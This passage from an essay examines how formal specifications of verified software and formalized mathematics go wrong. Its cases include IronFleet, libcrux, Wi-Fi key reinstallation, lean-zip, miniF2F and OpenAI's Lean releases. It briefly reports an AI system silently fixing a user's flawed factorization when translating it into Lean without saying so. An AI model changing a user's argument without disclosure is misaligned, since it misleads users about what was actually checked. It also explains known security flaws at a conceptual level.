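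Software can help by showing a name's definition wherever the name occurs. In *On the Use of Visualization in Formal Requirements Specification*, Dulac, Viguier and colleagues suggest generating several diagrams from one model, each highlighting what matters for a particular use. A reader of one diagram would still have to remember that it omits parts of the model. Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment used only small specifications and did not adequately test how readability changes with size.

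### Time and history

The shutdown table doesn't require the reactor to shut down quickly. A controller that reacted an hour late would still eventually give the right result for all four rows, so an engineer who audits only the table hasn't checked for delays. Heninger's document puts timing in a separate chapter because what a function does and how often it runs can change independently. Heitmeyer and colleagues check a model of an ideal system that leaves out timing.

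Tables also describe one moment or one change at a time, so they make it hard to see what follows from a long sequence of events. Heitmeyer and colleagues, for example, specify a simplified system that injects coolant into a reactor when the water pressure is too low, unless the operator has blocked the injection. One table defines when the pressure counts as too low, permitted or high. Another defines when a block starts and ends, and a third defines when coolant flows.

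Suppose the operator blocks injection while the pressure is at the permitted level, and the pressure then drops too low. The block ends only if the operator resets it or if the pressure moves into or out of the high range. Neither has happened, so no coolant flows. The plant's engineers may want this, but it is not written in any table cell. They would have to follow the sequence through all three tables to find it. The two mechanical checks would not flag it, because every table is complete and free of conflicts.

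## Errors found in the specifications of verified software

Running, testing and attacking verified software has exposed errors that review and proof did not catch. Researchers have found all four kinds of specification error (wrong requirements, missing requirements, vacuous specifications and untrue assumptions) in projects that advertise formal verification.

In some of these cases, the software misbehaved although its proof was valid. In others, the software worked correctly, but its specification would also have accepted a faulty version, so a later change to the code could introduce an error that verification would miss.

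### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, and it has to keep working when a computer crashes or a message goes missing. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that have machine-checked proofs and keep copies of the same data on several servers. Over more than eight months, they read the code and specifications, and ran the systems with a tool that repeated and reordered messages and interrupted disk operations.

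| Part of the system | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 2 | A check that could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool that reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Unverified code that connects the proved program to the network, the disk and its clients | 11 | A server that deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| The proved protocols | 0 | |

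The protocols are the difficult part of such systems, and the proofs seem to have worked there. Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. The errors in the specifications and tools had not affected any running server.

Reading the specification would not have revealed the errors in the verification tools. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the prover's output after a message reporting zero errors, so it missed a later message that the prover had crashed. It would then have accepted any program, even one that asserted something false. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it came with incompatible libraries.

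### Wrong requirements

The clearest examples of a wrong requirement come from libcrux, a cryptographic library that the company Cryspen develops in the programming language Rust. It includes ML-KEM, a US standard that lets two computers agree on a secret key and is meant to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM saves space by rounding numbers from 0 to 3,328 down to d bits, and later expands them again. To expand x, the standard and libcrux's F* specification use these formulas, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down:

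```
standard:       ⌊(3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋
specification:  ⌊(3329x + 1664)    / 2^d⌋
```

Adding half the divisor before rounding down gives the nearest whole number. The specification adds 1,664, half of 3,329, which is correct for the compression function directly above, where the divisor is 3,329, but not for this one. For d = 4 and x = 1, the standard gives 208 and the specification gives 312.

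Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptographic software, reports in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) that it found this error by careful reading. It also says that the two formulas disagree on every input for the five values of d that ML-KEM uses. That is true for d = 1, 4, 5 and 10, but for d = 11 they disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs. Both correctly expand 0 to 0 when d = 11, so an auditor who tested the specification only on that case would have missed the error.

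The specification of encryption has a similar fault. ML-KEM rewrites polynomials in a form that makes them quick to multiply, and has to convert the product back before adding anything to it. The specification omits this conversion for one half of the encrypted message, but includes it for the other half two lines earlier and for decryption thirty lines later. Symbolic Software reports that Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, introduced both errors with the first version of the file in August 2024. By that account, they lasted about 18 months and inexperience doesn't explain them.

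Neither error is a case of a valid proof about the wrong specification. The Rust code does the calculations correctly, so a proof that it met this specification should have failed. Nobody had completed that proof, because the project's settings made F* accept the relevant part without checking it, although the project's status page listed it as verified. The same settings hid a false intermediate theorem stating that numbers of up to 12 bits always fit into one bit. An auditor therefore has to read the specification and confirm that the checker ran.

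A wrong specification does more damage if the program follows it. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) describes nine years of experience with HACL*, an older verified library whose code is in Firefox and Linux. His team twice found errors in its specifications and had to change the code as well as the proofs, which implies that the proved code had been wrong too. He gives no details of either error.

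Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had found bugs in libcrux's verified code. Symbolic Software published its findings the same day, and they don't contradict his claim as it applies to the Rust code. Symbolic Software and Cryspen are in an open dispute, and Symbolic Software accuses Cryspen of blocking its account and closing its fixes. Anyone can check the two specification errors against the published standard without trusting either side.

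### Missing requirements

The best-known missing requirement concerns Wi-Fi. When a device joins a protected network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford proved that the key stays secret and that both sides agree on it. They wrote the proof by hand in a logic for protocols, but a machine-checked proof of the same properties would have omitted the same requirement.

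In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published the key-reinstallation attack. The device starts using the key when the third message arrives, and encrypts each packet with a combination of the key and a packet number that starts from its initial value. If the device's reply gets lost, the access point sends the third message again, so an attacker only has to block the reply. Many devices then installed the same key again and restarted the packet numbers, which meant that they encrypted two packets with the same sequence of random-looking bits k:

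```
c₁ = p₁ ⊕ k,   c₂ = p₂ ⊕ k     so     c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂
```

Here p₁ and p₂ are the packets, c₁ and c₂ are their encrypted versions, and ⊕ combines two sequences bit by bit so that combining with k twice cancels k out. Anyone who can guess the content of one packet can read the other. The attacker never learns the key, and both sides still agree on it, so everything He and colleagues proved remained true. Their model did not cover when a device should install the key, and no property required the device to install it only once.

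IronFleet's specification also lacks a requirement about repetition. The IronFleet library makes several servers behave like one. If a client asks for a counter to go up by 1 and the network delivers the request twice, the code ignores the duplicate, but the specification doesn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to remove this protection, and the altered program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allows the counter to reach any value after a single request.

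IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about this and that, as they understand "linearizability", the property they had proved, it does not include handling each request exactly once. They added a comment to the code saying so. Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug because programmers who use such a library generally expect the guarantee. Whichever side is right about the definition, a reader who relied on the property's name could have wrongly concluded that the library handles each request exactly once.

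*Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems* (Ji, 2023) describes FAST, a tool that searches for this kind of gap automatically. FAST makes small changes to verified code and checks whether the changed code still passes verification. If it does, FAST runs the project's tests, since a failed test suggests that the specification left out something the developers wanted. Ji applied FAST to Diem, a payment system that originated at Meta, and to s2n, Amazon's implementation of the protocol that secures web connections.

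| | Diem | s2n |
|---|---|---|
| Places where the tool could change the code | 404 | 6,772 |
| Changed versions that still passed verification | 16 | 348 |
| Changed versions examined by hand | 16 | 22 |
| Confirmed omissions in the specification | 13 | 21 |

Every Diem account has a sequence number that must go up by 1 with each transaction, so that nobody can submit the same payment twice. FAST changed the 1 to a 0, and the code still passed verification because the specification didn't mention the number at that point, but an ordinary unit test failed at once. Specialists with years of training in formal methods wrote the specifications for Diem and s2n, yet 8 of the 16 altered versions of Diem and 15 of the 22 examined for s2n failed programmers' tests.

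The original code was correct in these cases, but the omissions Ji found could let a later mistake through. Some would matter less than others. For example, another change to Diem set a currency's exchange rate to zero and passed both the proof and the tests, but the system no longer used that rate.

### One theorem about data compression

The data-compression program lean-zip, which ten AI agents wrote and proved correct, illustrates how much a short theorem can leave open. Its main theorem comes to this:

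```
for every data and every compression level:
    if data is smaller than 1024³ bytes, then
    decompress(compress(data, level)) = ok(data)
```

The "ok" means that decompression succeeds instead of reporting an error. The theorem alone permits a program that saves no space, or one whose files no other software could read. For example, the program could write the bytes in reverse order and reverse them again to decompress. The theorem covers only what lean-zip's own compressor produces, so it doesn't require lean-zip to open files made by other programs or to handle damaged or malicious files.

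Other theorems may close some of these gaps. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) reports that the proofs also cover DEFLATE, the standard compression format, and the program's error-detecting checksum. But the blog post quotes only the round-trip theorem and doesn't explain whether any other theorem ties the output to the published standard. An auditor would have to read any such theorem too before concluding that other programs can open lean-zip's files.

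In April 2026, the blog's author had an AI agent attack lean-zip for a weekend, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not know the code was verified. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. It found two defects in 105,823,818 runs.

One bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives. A ZIP file records the size of its contents in a header, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashed the program. Nobody had proved anything about this part of lean-zip, so there was no specification to audit.

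### A check that could never fail

Fonseca and colleagues found one vacuous specification. Chapar promises that anyone who sees the effect of an action can also see its cause, and one of its example programs tests this with a photo. One client saves a photo and then marks the post as "Uploaded". Another client reads the post and checks the photo:

```
if post = "Uploaded":
    intended check:  photo is not empty
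    actual check:    post is not empty
```

The check tests only that the post isn't empty, which is always true because the check runs only if the post contains the word "Uploaded". The verification therefore succeeded without testing whether the photo had arrived. The mistake is one wrong word, and Chapar's developers agreed to correct it.

### Assumptions that turned out to be untrue

Most of the failures in running systems came from outside the proofs. Chapar's proof, like the published algorithm, assumes that the network delivers every message exactly once, but its servers used UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or repeat messages. When a message arrived twice, the server applied an old update again and overwrote newer data, so a client could see the reply to a request but not the request. Chapar's developers answered that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as stated, which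 is correct, just as Lean's merge sort theorem is correct for transitive comparisons.

Verdi relied on unverified code that assumed a single network read would return a complete request and that the log on disk would never end in the middle of an entry after a crash. A Verdi server could also crash when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The crash came from a proved function that ran out of working memory, and the proof didn't cover memory use.

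The other defect in lean-zip's tests was in Lean itself. When a program asks for an array of n bytes, Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program, adds 24 bytes for its own records. On a 64-bit computer, the sum wraps round if n is close to the largest possible number:

```
24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1)  =  2⁶⁴ + 23,   which the computer stores as 23
```

An addition in the Lean 4 runtime produced a result too large for its integer type, as in Java's binary search. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes and allowed the program to read far more data into them, which can corrupt memory. The error affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a malicious ZIP file could trigger it. A proof can rule out this kind of error in the program, but not in a runtime that the proof assumes is correct.

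Cryptographic libraries have the same weak points. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports 13 defects in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs, nine of them in unverified code. One made the messaging app Signal fail to decrypt messages. Another was a counter in hpke-rs that returned to zero after too many messages, which made the library reuse nonces, numbers that should be used only once per key. Nonce reuse also broke Wi-Fi encryption.

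The remaining four were in specifications and proofs. Three were the errors in ML-KEM described above, and the fourth was a wrong description of a multiplication in ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. The proofs used this description as an axiom, a statement assumed without proof, so anything derived from it was unreliable.

Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, so these are not independent reports. In April 2026, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* put the total at 16 across six of Cryspen's projects. Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptography and found the same types of failure in both, but the projects differed considerably in how clearly they documented what they had proved and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

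### What a careful reader could have seen

An auditor can notice some of these errors by reading the specification alone. To notice the others, they need a document to compare it with, or knowledge that the specification doesn't contain.

| Error | Kind | Did the software misbehave? | What a reader needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapar's check of the photo | Vacuous | No | Only the text |
| libcrux's missing conversion | Wrong requirement | No | Neighbouring lines or the standard |
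| libcrux's rounding constant | Wrong requirement | No | The standard |
| IronFleet's repeated requests | Missing requirement | No | The definition of the property, and the fact that networks repeat messages |
| Diem's sequence number | Missing requirement | No | Some knowledge of payment fraud |
| Wi-Fi's repeated installation | Missing requirement | Yes | Details of the encryption that uses the key |
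| lean-zip's archive reader | No specification | Yes | A list of the parts without theorems |
| Chapar's repeated messages | Untrue assumption | Yes | The network protocol in the code |
| Lean's memory error | Untrue assumption | Yes | The source code of the runtime |

Finding any of the harmful errors in this list required information from outside the specification and the text near it. Errors in unverified code also outnumber errors in specifications, by 11 to 2 in Fonseca and colleagues' study and by 9 to 4 in Kobeissi's. Even a perfect reading of the main theorems would therefore have prevented few of the known failures.

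The selection of cases exaggerates this contrast, because people notice when a program crashes but not when a correct program has a faulty specification. The two errors in HACL* also don't fit the pattern, since the code followed the faulty specification.

Auditing the code of the verified parts instead would not have caught the harmful errors in the table. Someone reviewing lean-zip's compression code has no more reason to open Lean's runtime than someone reading its theorem. A review of the whole program would, however, have included the archive reader's code. To look for such errors, an auditor can ask for a list of everything the proofs don't cover and review that code in the usual way. Bhargavan recommends the same division of work and reports that bugs in his projects mostly appeared in unverified code.

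### Where testing found nothing

The proved parts have held up well under heavy testing. The best evidence concerns CompCert, the verified C compiler. In a 2011 study, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared how the compiled programs behaved. A compiler whose result differed from the others had probably translated the program wrongly.

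Fonseca and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. That is not an exceptionally low number for one compiler, but none of CompCert's wrong translations came from its proved optimizations. Several came from a stage the proof did not yet cover, which prepares the C source for the rest of the compiler. Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time testing CompCert and could not find a wrong translation in the version then under development.

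"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports a gap in the specification of CompCert, a verified C compiler. CompCert's description of PowerPC processors left out the limit on how large a number certain instructions can contain, so the compiler produced an invalid instruction. The assembler, the program that turns instructions into machine code, rejected it. A reader could have found this omission by comparing the description with the processor's manual.

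The result for lean-zip is similar but comes from a single weekend of fuzzing. The agent found no memory errors or undefined behaviour outside the archive reader and Lean's runtime. This kind of fuzzing detects crashes and memory misuse, but it would mostly miss a program that produced the wrong output without crashing.

Fonseca and colleagues also counted the protocol bugs that users had reported in one year in four widely used distributed systems without proofs. There were 12, compared with none found in the three verified systems. The researchers do not treat this as a comparison of error rates, because the unverified systems are much larger, have far more users and come from bigger teams.

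They explain the absence of protocol bugs by the need for two matching mistakes. A proved program can break a required property only if the code contains an error and the specification or the verifier happens to let that same error through. If p is the probability of the error in the code and q is the probability that the specification allows it, then

```
independent mistakes:                P(failure) = p × q
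same misunderstanding behind both:   P(failure) ≈ p
```

If the specification and the program each had a 10% chance of containing a mistake, independent mistakes would cause a failure 1% of the time. The benefit of checking one against the other shrinks if the same people write both, or adjust one to fit the other, as De Millo and colleagues complained in 1979.

### What the cases reveal about error rates

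These cases show that specialists write wrong specifications and that the errors can last for years. They don't show what share of specifications are wrong, because researchers chose which systems to examine and nobody counts the verified systems that no outsider has checked. That share also depends on what counts as an error, as the disagreement about IronFleet shows.

The number of errors known in any one system's specification is a minimum. Ji examined only 22 of the 348 altered versions of s2n that passed verification, and gave priority to those that failed tests. Ji confirmed omissions in 21 of those 22, but that rate can't be extrapolated to the other 326. The figures for Diem are more informative because Ji examined all 16 altered versions that passed. Thirteen revealed a real omission, and other changes might have revealed more, since FAST tried only one random change in most places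 in the code.

Clean test results allow a rough upper limit. If a program failed on a share ε of the inputs, and n random tests found no failure, then with 95% confidence

```
(1 − ε)^n ≥ 0.05,    so    ε ≤ about 3/n
```

For lean-zip's 106 million runs, the limit is about one input in 35 million. It applies only to the kinds of failure that the agent could detect and to inputs like those it generated. An attacker can deliberately construct other inputs, such as the 156-byte ZIP file.

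The closest figure to an error rate over time is for HACL*, a library with 245,000 lines of F*, which has had two known specification errors in nine years. Bhargavan doesn't state how many of those lines are specifications, so we can't calculate errors per line of specification. He reports that bugs were more common in the C support code, which has only 1,800 lines and no proof.

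## Errors found in formal statements of mathematics

Specifications ought to be easiest to audit in mathematics. Statements are usually much shorter than their proofs, as in Miranda's example of Fermat's Last Theorem, and mathematicians mostly agree on what the statements mean.

The first advantage of auditing the specification, its shorter length, is real but smaller than file sizes suggest. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science with Lean proofs, with the theorem statements in separate files. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, found that the proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. But a referee would read the written proofs, not the Lean ones. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) gives the length of the release as 249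 pages. At 50 lines a page, the statements would fill about 34 pages, which makes the ratio about 7 to 1.

Those 34 pages also contain 218 new definitions, nearly six for every theorem. The files use these instead of relying on Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, whose definitions many people have reviewed. An auditor has to compare each new definition with the usual meaning of the term.

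Many theorems can't yet be stated without such definitions. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, looked at 207 papers that this leading journal had published since 2020. They judged that Lean could express the main theorem directly for only 40 papers, and that writing the definitions for 30 others would be a major research project.

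The second advantage, agreement about meaning, is also incomplete. Browning and colleagues were surprised by how often authors rely on conventions that only specialists know. For example, a "solution" of a differential equation may be a smooth function or one of several weaker objects, and the theorem and the paper's definitions do not always make clear which.

### How a plausible statement goes wrong

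Every expression in Lean must have a value, so Mathlib defines 1/0 as 0. For natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), 2 − 5 is also 0. The claim "if a − b = 0, then a = b" is therefore true for integers but false for natural numbers in Lean, although it is written the same way for both. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of five collections of Lean problems, found several problems whose meaning had changed because of natural-number subtraction.

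Published theorems can also fail in extreme cases. Browning and colleagues describe one that bounds a probability above by a multiple of log ℓ, where the whole number ℓ measures the size of certain sets. If ℓ is 1, the bound is 0, but the probability is positive. No specialist would apply the theorem to that case, but a faithful Lean version would include it and therefore be false.

Leaving out a condition can make a statement either too strong or too weak:

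```
for every X with properties A and B, …      without B: a stronger claim, which may be false
there is an X with properties A and B       without B: a weaker claim, which is easier to prove
```

A mistake that makes a formal statement unprovable often comes to light when somebody tries to prove the theorem and fails. If the mistake makes the proof easier instead, only a reader who compares the statement with the original is likely to notice it.

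An unwanted condition can also empty a theorem of content. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LeanReviewBench*, traced an example through the history of a Lean project on statistical learning. The theorem is about random amounts whose expected value is zero, like a gambler's winnings in each round of a fair game. Translated into those terms, the developers first wrote the conditions like this and later corrected them:

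```
first version:  the winnings of round k are known before round k
corrected:      the winnings of round k are known after round k

both versions:  given what is known before round k, the expected winnings are 0
```

If the winnings are already known and their expected value is 0, the winnings themselves must be 0, so the first version applied only to games in which nobody wins or loses anything. Each condition looks reasonable by itself, and Lean accepted the proof. The developers found the mistake themselves and gave the correction a title that began "Fix vacuity".

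### How often audits find errors

The best-known audit is of miniF2F, a collection of competition problems used to measure how well AI systems prove theorems. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports errors in about 40% of the formal statements. Most of the problems were also easier in Lean than intended. These are school-level problems with short statements and no unfamiliar definitions, so they should have been among the easiest to formalize correctly.

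Formal Conjectures, a public collection led by Google DeepMind, contains open and solved research problems stated in Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports 291 corrected misformalizations among 7,559 statements, or one for every 26 statements. Browning and colleagues report 511 corrections and 3,604 statements as of 2 October 2026, or one for every 7. The two papers' counting methods evidently differ, and both totals include only errors that somebody has noticed.

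At least 83% of the 291 errors were mistranslations of informal statements that were accurate and explicit, so ambiguity in the original problems caused few of them.

Neither figure measures how good a careful audit can be, because the statements had gone through different amounts of review. The work of Browning and colleagues comes closer. Over ten months they wrote 50 theorem statements by hand, and mathematicians experienced in Lean reviewed each one in depth. The team then asked AI systems to look for mistakes, and people checked what the systems reported.

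| Result of the AI audit | Papers |
|---|---|
| No significant problem | 32 |
| Mistake in the Lean statement | 11 |
| Missing condition in the published theorem, which made it false | 7 |

Experts who knew both the mathematics and the notation had therefore missed mistakes in 11 of 50 statements (22%). That is a minimum, since the AI systems may have missed others. The team had also started with the theorems that were easiest to state, and 36 of the 50 came from the easiest group. However, the reviewers had presumably already fixed many mistakes, and the team corrected the remaining 11 before publishing. The team reports that nobody has found another mistake since.

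Statements taken from larger Lean projects also contain errors. Automatic checks flagged 373 statements in one such collection, *RLM25*. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports that a review of these found 184 translation errors and 21 errors in the original text. The rest included 149 false alarms, so the checks reduce the reading, but someone still has to review what they flag.

### Open problems solved in the wrong form

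An open problem has no known proof that could reveal a mistake in its formal statement, so if an AI system suddenly solves one, the statement may be wrong. Google DeepMind regularly runs its prover AlphaProof on the Formal Conjectures collection. *Formal Conjectures* reports that inspecting the resulting proofs and disproofs mostly uncovers misformalizations. AI systems have also solved some of the problems as intended, including nine from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

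Erdős Problem 124 shows how hard it can be to tell an error in the formalization from an error in the source. In late 2025, Boris Alexeev used an AI prover called Aristotle to prove the version in the collection. The formal statement contained an unintended extra condition, which did no harm because the proof didn't use it. The bigger problem was that Erdős had left out a key requirement in two of the three papers where he posed the question. The mathematician Terence Tao later pointed out this omission and noted that, without the requirement, the answer follows from a known result. A faithful translation of either paper would have had the same flaw.

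A variant of the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions failed for a different reason. The conjecture, which is still open, is that any smooth four-dimensional space resembling a sphere in a certain loose sense is the same as the sphere. Mathematicians assume that any two points of such a space have separate neighbourhoods, but the Lean definition did not require this. It therefore admitted spaces that would not count as counterexamples to the actual conjecture. *h1* (2026), which describes an AI prover and an audit of the collection, credits Deicyde (2026) with a counterexample to the old statement.

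Some problems require an answer as well as a proof. One open problem in quantum theory is to find the largest possible number of "mutually unbiased bases", which are sets of measurements with a special relationship. If solvers may write any expression as their answer, they can write "the largest possible number of mutually unbiased bases", and Lean will accept a proof that this number equals itself. *h1* therefore fixes the answer in advance, or leaves the problem out if fixing it would remove the mathematical question.

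Formalizing a problem sometimes improves the original statement. Erdős Problem 978 asked whether, for a polynomial f of degree k, f(n) is "(k−2)-power-free" for infinitely many n, meaning that no prime's (k−2)th power divides f(n). When k is 3, this requires that no prime divide f(n) at all, which is not what Erdős intended. After several attempts to write the problem in Lean, the informal version now requires k to be greater than 3 and not a power of two. It also excludes polynomials whose values are all divisible by the (k−2)th power of the same prime.

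### What a careful audit involves

The Liquid Tensor Experiment became a model for presenting a large formal proof to people who won't read it. In December 2020, Peter Scholze challenged users of proof assistants to check a difficult theorem of his and Dustin Clausen's, and a team led by Johan Commelin finished the Lean proof in July 2022. The team put the theorem and the definitions it needs in a short, separate file, and added a folder of examples that test those definitions. The examples prove facts that would not hold if a definition were wrong, so a mathematician can judge a definition by its consequences as well as its text.

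Formal Conjectures encourages the same practice, and 36% of its statements are tests or basic facts about definitions. A test can only rule out the mistakes it checks for, but tests of the empty case or of zero are quick to write, and these cases cause many of the errors.

The proof of the Kepler conjecture shows why people also have to compare the theorem with the original claim. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, about 74%. Thomas Hales's team finished a formal proof, Flyspeck, in 2014. Instead of describing the density of an infinite arrangement directly, the theorem describes the density inside a ball of radius r. According to Kallel and El Louadi, Scharf noticed in 2017 that two quantifiers were in a different order from the intended version:

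```
proved:    for every arrangement there is a c such that, for every r,
               density inside radius r  ≤  π/√18 + c/r
intended:  there is a c such that, for every arrangement and every r,
               density inside radius r  ≤  π/√18 + c/r
```

In the proved version, c can differ between arrangements. Kallel and El Louadi use this as an example of a mismatch that no mechanical check reveals, but it doesn't weaken the conjecture. For any one arrangement, c/r shrinks to zero as r grows, so the density in all of space is at most π/√18. The theorem only lacks a guarantee that every arrangement approaches the limit at the same rate. Somebody had to work this out on paper, outside the formal proof.

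Software can check that the statement proved is the one that was approved. A tool called Comparator takes a trusted file, which contains the statement and its definitions with the proof left blank, and a submission meant to supply the proof. It checks that the submission proves the same statement under the same definitions and uses only permitted axioms. OpenAI's August release included files for this check.

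A paper's Lean files may compile even though its main theorem depends on an unproved step or the files prove something weaker. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes LeanTrail, which checks separately for unproved steps and for mismatches with the paper. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that shows each condition of the Lean theorem beside the paper's corresponding assumption and marks conditions that the paper leaves implicit. One paper's Lean version has about 26,000 lines, but its authors can check a theorem's conditions one at a time without reading the proofs.

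A trusted statement is most valuable if people wrote it before anyone had a proof. When OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, it used the statement already in Formal Conjectures and changed only technical details such as imports and notation. The proof settled two of the four alternatives in the official prize problem. Existing statements in the collection also helped confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about polynomials. These statements meet De Millo and colleagues' demand that people write a specification independently of what they check against it. Such statements exist only for problems that somebody has already thought worth stating, and the Poincaré example shows that an old statement can still be wrong.

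### OpenAI's release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model that had been given roughly 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others.

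*MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 201 main results from 173 of the Lean projects. Its clearest finding concerns a manuscript that claims to construct a two-dimensional shape, built from triangles, with certain unusual properties. The main theorem in Lean is stated only as a name, `MainStatement`, and an auditor has to follow its definitions to learn what it requires. None of those definitions requires the shape to be two-dimensional, so the theorem proves only the weaker result that such a shape exists, possibly in a higher dimension.

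OpenAI's project notes had disclosed this omission, but a reader who trusted the statement "proved in Lean" without checking the notes would overestimate what had been proved. An AI system that searched the whole project also missed the omission and reported that the theorem matched the claim.

Shen and colleagues call their review preliminary and give no error rate. They mostly compared the theorems with comments in the Lean files, and a comment can match its theorem while both differ from the manuscript. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) looked at 38 of the families and classified the main result as formalized in 19. In five others, only a companion result had a Lean version. The paper based these labels on the files and their descriptions, and doesn't claim to have compiled the proofs.

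An outside study, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), compared steps in the written version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, released in September, with the corresponding steps in Lean. One lemma in the written proof bounds a function's first m derivatives using the first m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean version needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Another estimate differs between the two versions in both its result and its method.

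They explain how this can happen with a small example. The claim is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gave an AI system this wrong argument for it and asked for a Lean translation:

```
wrong argument:  x³ − x² − x + 1  =  (x − 1)(x + 1)²,   and neither factor is negative
AI's version:    x³ − x² − x + 1  =  (x − 1)²(x + 1),   and neither factor is negative
```

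The AI system repaired the factorization without telling the user, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but the user's argument is still wrong, and the Lean proof provides no evidence for that argument.

Bastounis and colleagues don't dispute the Lean theorem about Navier–Stokes or claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs. The finding therefore doesn't weaken the case for auditing the statement, but it shows that such an audit covers only the statement. Anyone who wants to use a lemma from the paper has to referee that lemma or use its Lean version.

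They also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, because whether an expression has a meaning can depend on a question that no computer can answer. This rules out a perfect automatic translator for every text. The limit matters less to an auditor, who judges one statement at a time and can ask its author what it means.

### Auditing a statement and refereeing a proof

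One of OpenAI's August results is a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns infinite groups and the algebras that mathematicians build from them. The formal statement is 223 lines long, including 22 definitions. Kallel and El Louadi think the right reader could get through it in an afternoon, but deciding whether the definitions are right takes a specialist in these algebras who is fluent in Lean and willing to spend days on the task. The release recorded the result's review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI systems had done the reviewing.

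A critic soon claimed that the groups in the proof lack a property that the conjecture requires. Others disagreed, and the question was still open four weeks later. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that reading the statement can't settle such a dispute. That seems too pessimistic, because by their own account the Lean statement includes the property, defined in the standard way, and the checker accepted a proof that the groups have it. Unless the checker is faulty, the critic can be right only about the written argument. The auditor still has to examine the other definitions, one of which may cover too narrow a range of cases, but doesn't have to follow how the groups were built.

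Refereeing the proof would take longer than checking its formal statement. In late October, OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide whether they are convinced. Reading the Lean proof is no better. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) analysed 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and found that 40% of the proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% in Mathlib. Many of the steps that should guide a reader are therefore unnecessary.

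But a statement audit doesn't do everything a referee does. When OpenAI announced a counterexample to another Erdős problem in May 2026, five mathematicians published a shorter version of the argument the same day, explained which earlier ideas it used, and checked it. They could judge whether the result was new and what else the method might prove, while auditing a Lean statement would have shown them only that the counterexample exists.

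Kallel and El Louadi also point out that cheaper proofs do nothing to increase the supply of auditors. If the specialists in a field can spare H hours a month and each audit takes a hours, then

```
results that people can audit in a month  =  H / a
```

however many proofs AI systems produce. If each of the 201 results that Shen and colleagues reviewed took a specialist two days, auditing them all would take about 400 working days, or nearly two person-years. That is far less than it would take to referee 201 research papers, but the work falls to people who know both the subject and Lean. Even they made mistakes in at least a fifth of the statements that Browning and colleagues had already reviewed.

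## Checking a specification without relying on reading it

Even experts miss errors when they read specifications, so researchers have looked for checks that rely less on reading. These checks compare a specification with sample results, with faulty programs or with a second specification of the same task. Each finds only some kinds of error, and none is good at finding an untrue assumption about the environment, because people choose the examples with the same assumption in mind. Engineers who believe that a network never repeats a message are unlikely to write a test in which it does.

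### Asking about examples

TiCoder, the tool that helped developers judge AI-written code, asks people about individual results. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, illustrate it with a request for a function that recognises sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore. The text "aa_bb" clearly qualifies, but the request doesn't settle whether "aa_bb_cc" does. TiCoder then works as follows:

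1. An AI system writes several programs for the request, and several tests.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
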